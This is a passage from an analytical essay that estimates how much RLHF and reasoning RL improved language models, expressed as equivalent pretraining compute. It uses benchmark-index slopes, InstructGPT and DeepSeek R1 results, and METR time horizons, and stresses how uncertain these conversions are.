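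If a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, then an improvement of Δ points has

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ / s)

To convert the gains from reasoning training into pretraining compute, we need a value of s for the index. Meta trained each size of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so pretraining compute rose roughly in line with the number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 115.4 on the public index and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 129.0. The larger model therefore gained 13.6 points from 51 times the compute, which makes s 8.0 points per tenfold increase. At this rate, o1's 13.9-point lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to the gain from about 54 times the pretraining compute (10^(13.9/8.0)).

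Other pairs of models give very different rates:

| Step | Gain on the index | At 15.2 points per tenfold (Llama 2, 7B to 70B) | At 8.0 (Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B) | At 4.6 (Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 8 times | 54 times | over 1,000 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 6.6 | 3 times | 7 times | 28 times |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct to Thinking | 5.7 | 2 times | 5 times | 18 times |

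A small change in the slope changes the estimate greatly, because the slope is in the exponent. The scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model that runs from 104 to 121. The table therefore supports only the rough claim that reasoning RL was worth several times the pretraining compute, and perhaps far more. It also leaves out the extra compute needed to generate the longer answers.

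The gain from RLHF is harder to convert into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute, because it depends on the measure used. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had pretrained both sizes on about the same amount of text, so measured by labeller preference, the compute-equivalent gain was at least 175/1.3, or about 135. But on the reading-comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuAD, InstructGPT scored below a GPT-3 of the same size, so its gain was less than 1. On GPT-4's exams, RLHF added 0.3 points. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 15 points (an invented figure), that would be a gain of 1.05.

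Preference ratings inflate the compute-equivalent gain because pretraining raises them so little. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised a model's share of votes by 2 points and RLHF raised it by 20. The formula would give a compute-equivalent gain of 10 billion. Nobody would train a model that large to make it answer questions, so the figure mainly measures how poor a substitute pretraining is for RLHF. A carefully written prompt is a substitute that takes far less compute. Ratings also inflate the gain by rewarding length and style.

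AIME favors reasoning RL in a similar way, because ordinary assistants improved slowly on it as they grew larger, while o1 improved greatly. A developer can therefore make either method look better by choosing a test that favors it.

A fair conversion between the gains from each stage would need a test on which pretraining, human feedback and reasoning RL all steadily raise scores, and versions of one model from before and after each stage. The base model would need a good prompt, and every version would need the same computing power per answer. No published comparison meets all these conditions. METR's experiment with GPT-4 came close in one respect, by comparing the gain from post-training with the gain from moving to a newer model.

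### Usability, problem solving and agents

There is good evidence that RLHF improved usability more than reasoning training did, but some of that gain came from imitating example answers rather than from reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's first stage, fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten solutions produced a model that scored 71.7% on IFEval and 50.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6% and 24.7%. On AlpacaEval, that imitation accounts for 25 of the 63 points between R1-Zero and the finished R1. The InstructGPT results measure the effect of human feedback more directly, because labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model that had only imitated examples. It is fairer to say that example answers and human comparisons together made models usable, and that the comparisons provided a large part of the improvement.

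The evidence suggests that reasoning RL improved problem solving more than RLHF did. RLHF left GPT-4's exam results almost unchanged, while R1-Zero's AIME score rose about fivefold without any human preference data. The equal-loss comparison and both pairs of open models on the public index also support this. The evidence is weaker for tasks without a checkable answer. OpenAI's preference test found no general advantage in writing, and the public index leaves out most tests that could show one.

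Agents seem to need both kinds of training, in proportions that depend on the task. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI introduced the public index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, the 18.3 points between GPT-4o and o3 would mean tasks nearly 13 times as long. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* finds that Anthropic's version of the index also follows the time horizon closely. So models that do better on benchmarks generally finish longer tasks, and reasoning RL produced much of the benchmark improvement after 2024. But every model in these comparisons was already an assistant that could follow instructions and use tools.

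DeepSeek's intermediate versions show how much the proportions can vary. SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real software bugs, and Aider's test measures how well it edits code in several programming languages using a fixed format.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Aider |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| After first fine-tuning | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| After reasoning RL | 44.6% | 25.6% |
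| After second fine-tuning | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Finished R1 | 49.2% | 53.3% |

On SWE-bench, R1-Zero could already fix most of the faults that the finished model could. But DeepSeek ran that test with a program that led the model through fixed steps, so R1-Zero didn't have to plan the work or decide when to stop. On Aider's test, R1-Zero scored less than a quarter as high as the finished model. The largest single improvement on that test came from the second round of fine-tuning, which used imitation and no reinforcement learning.
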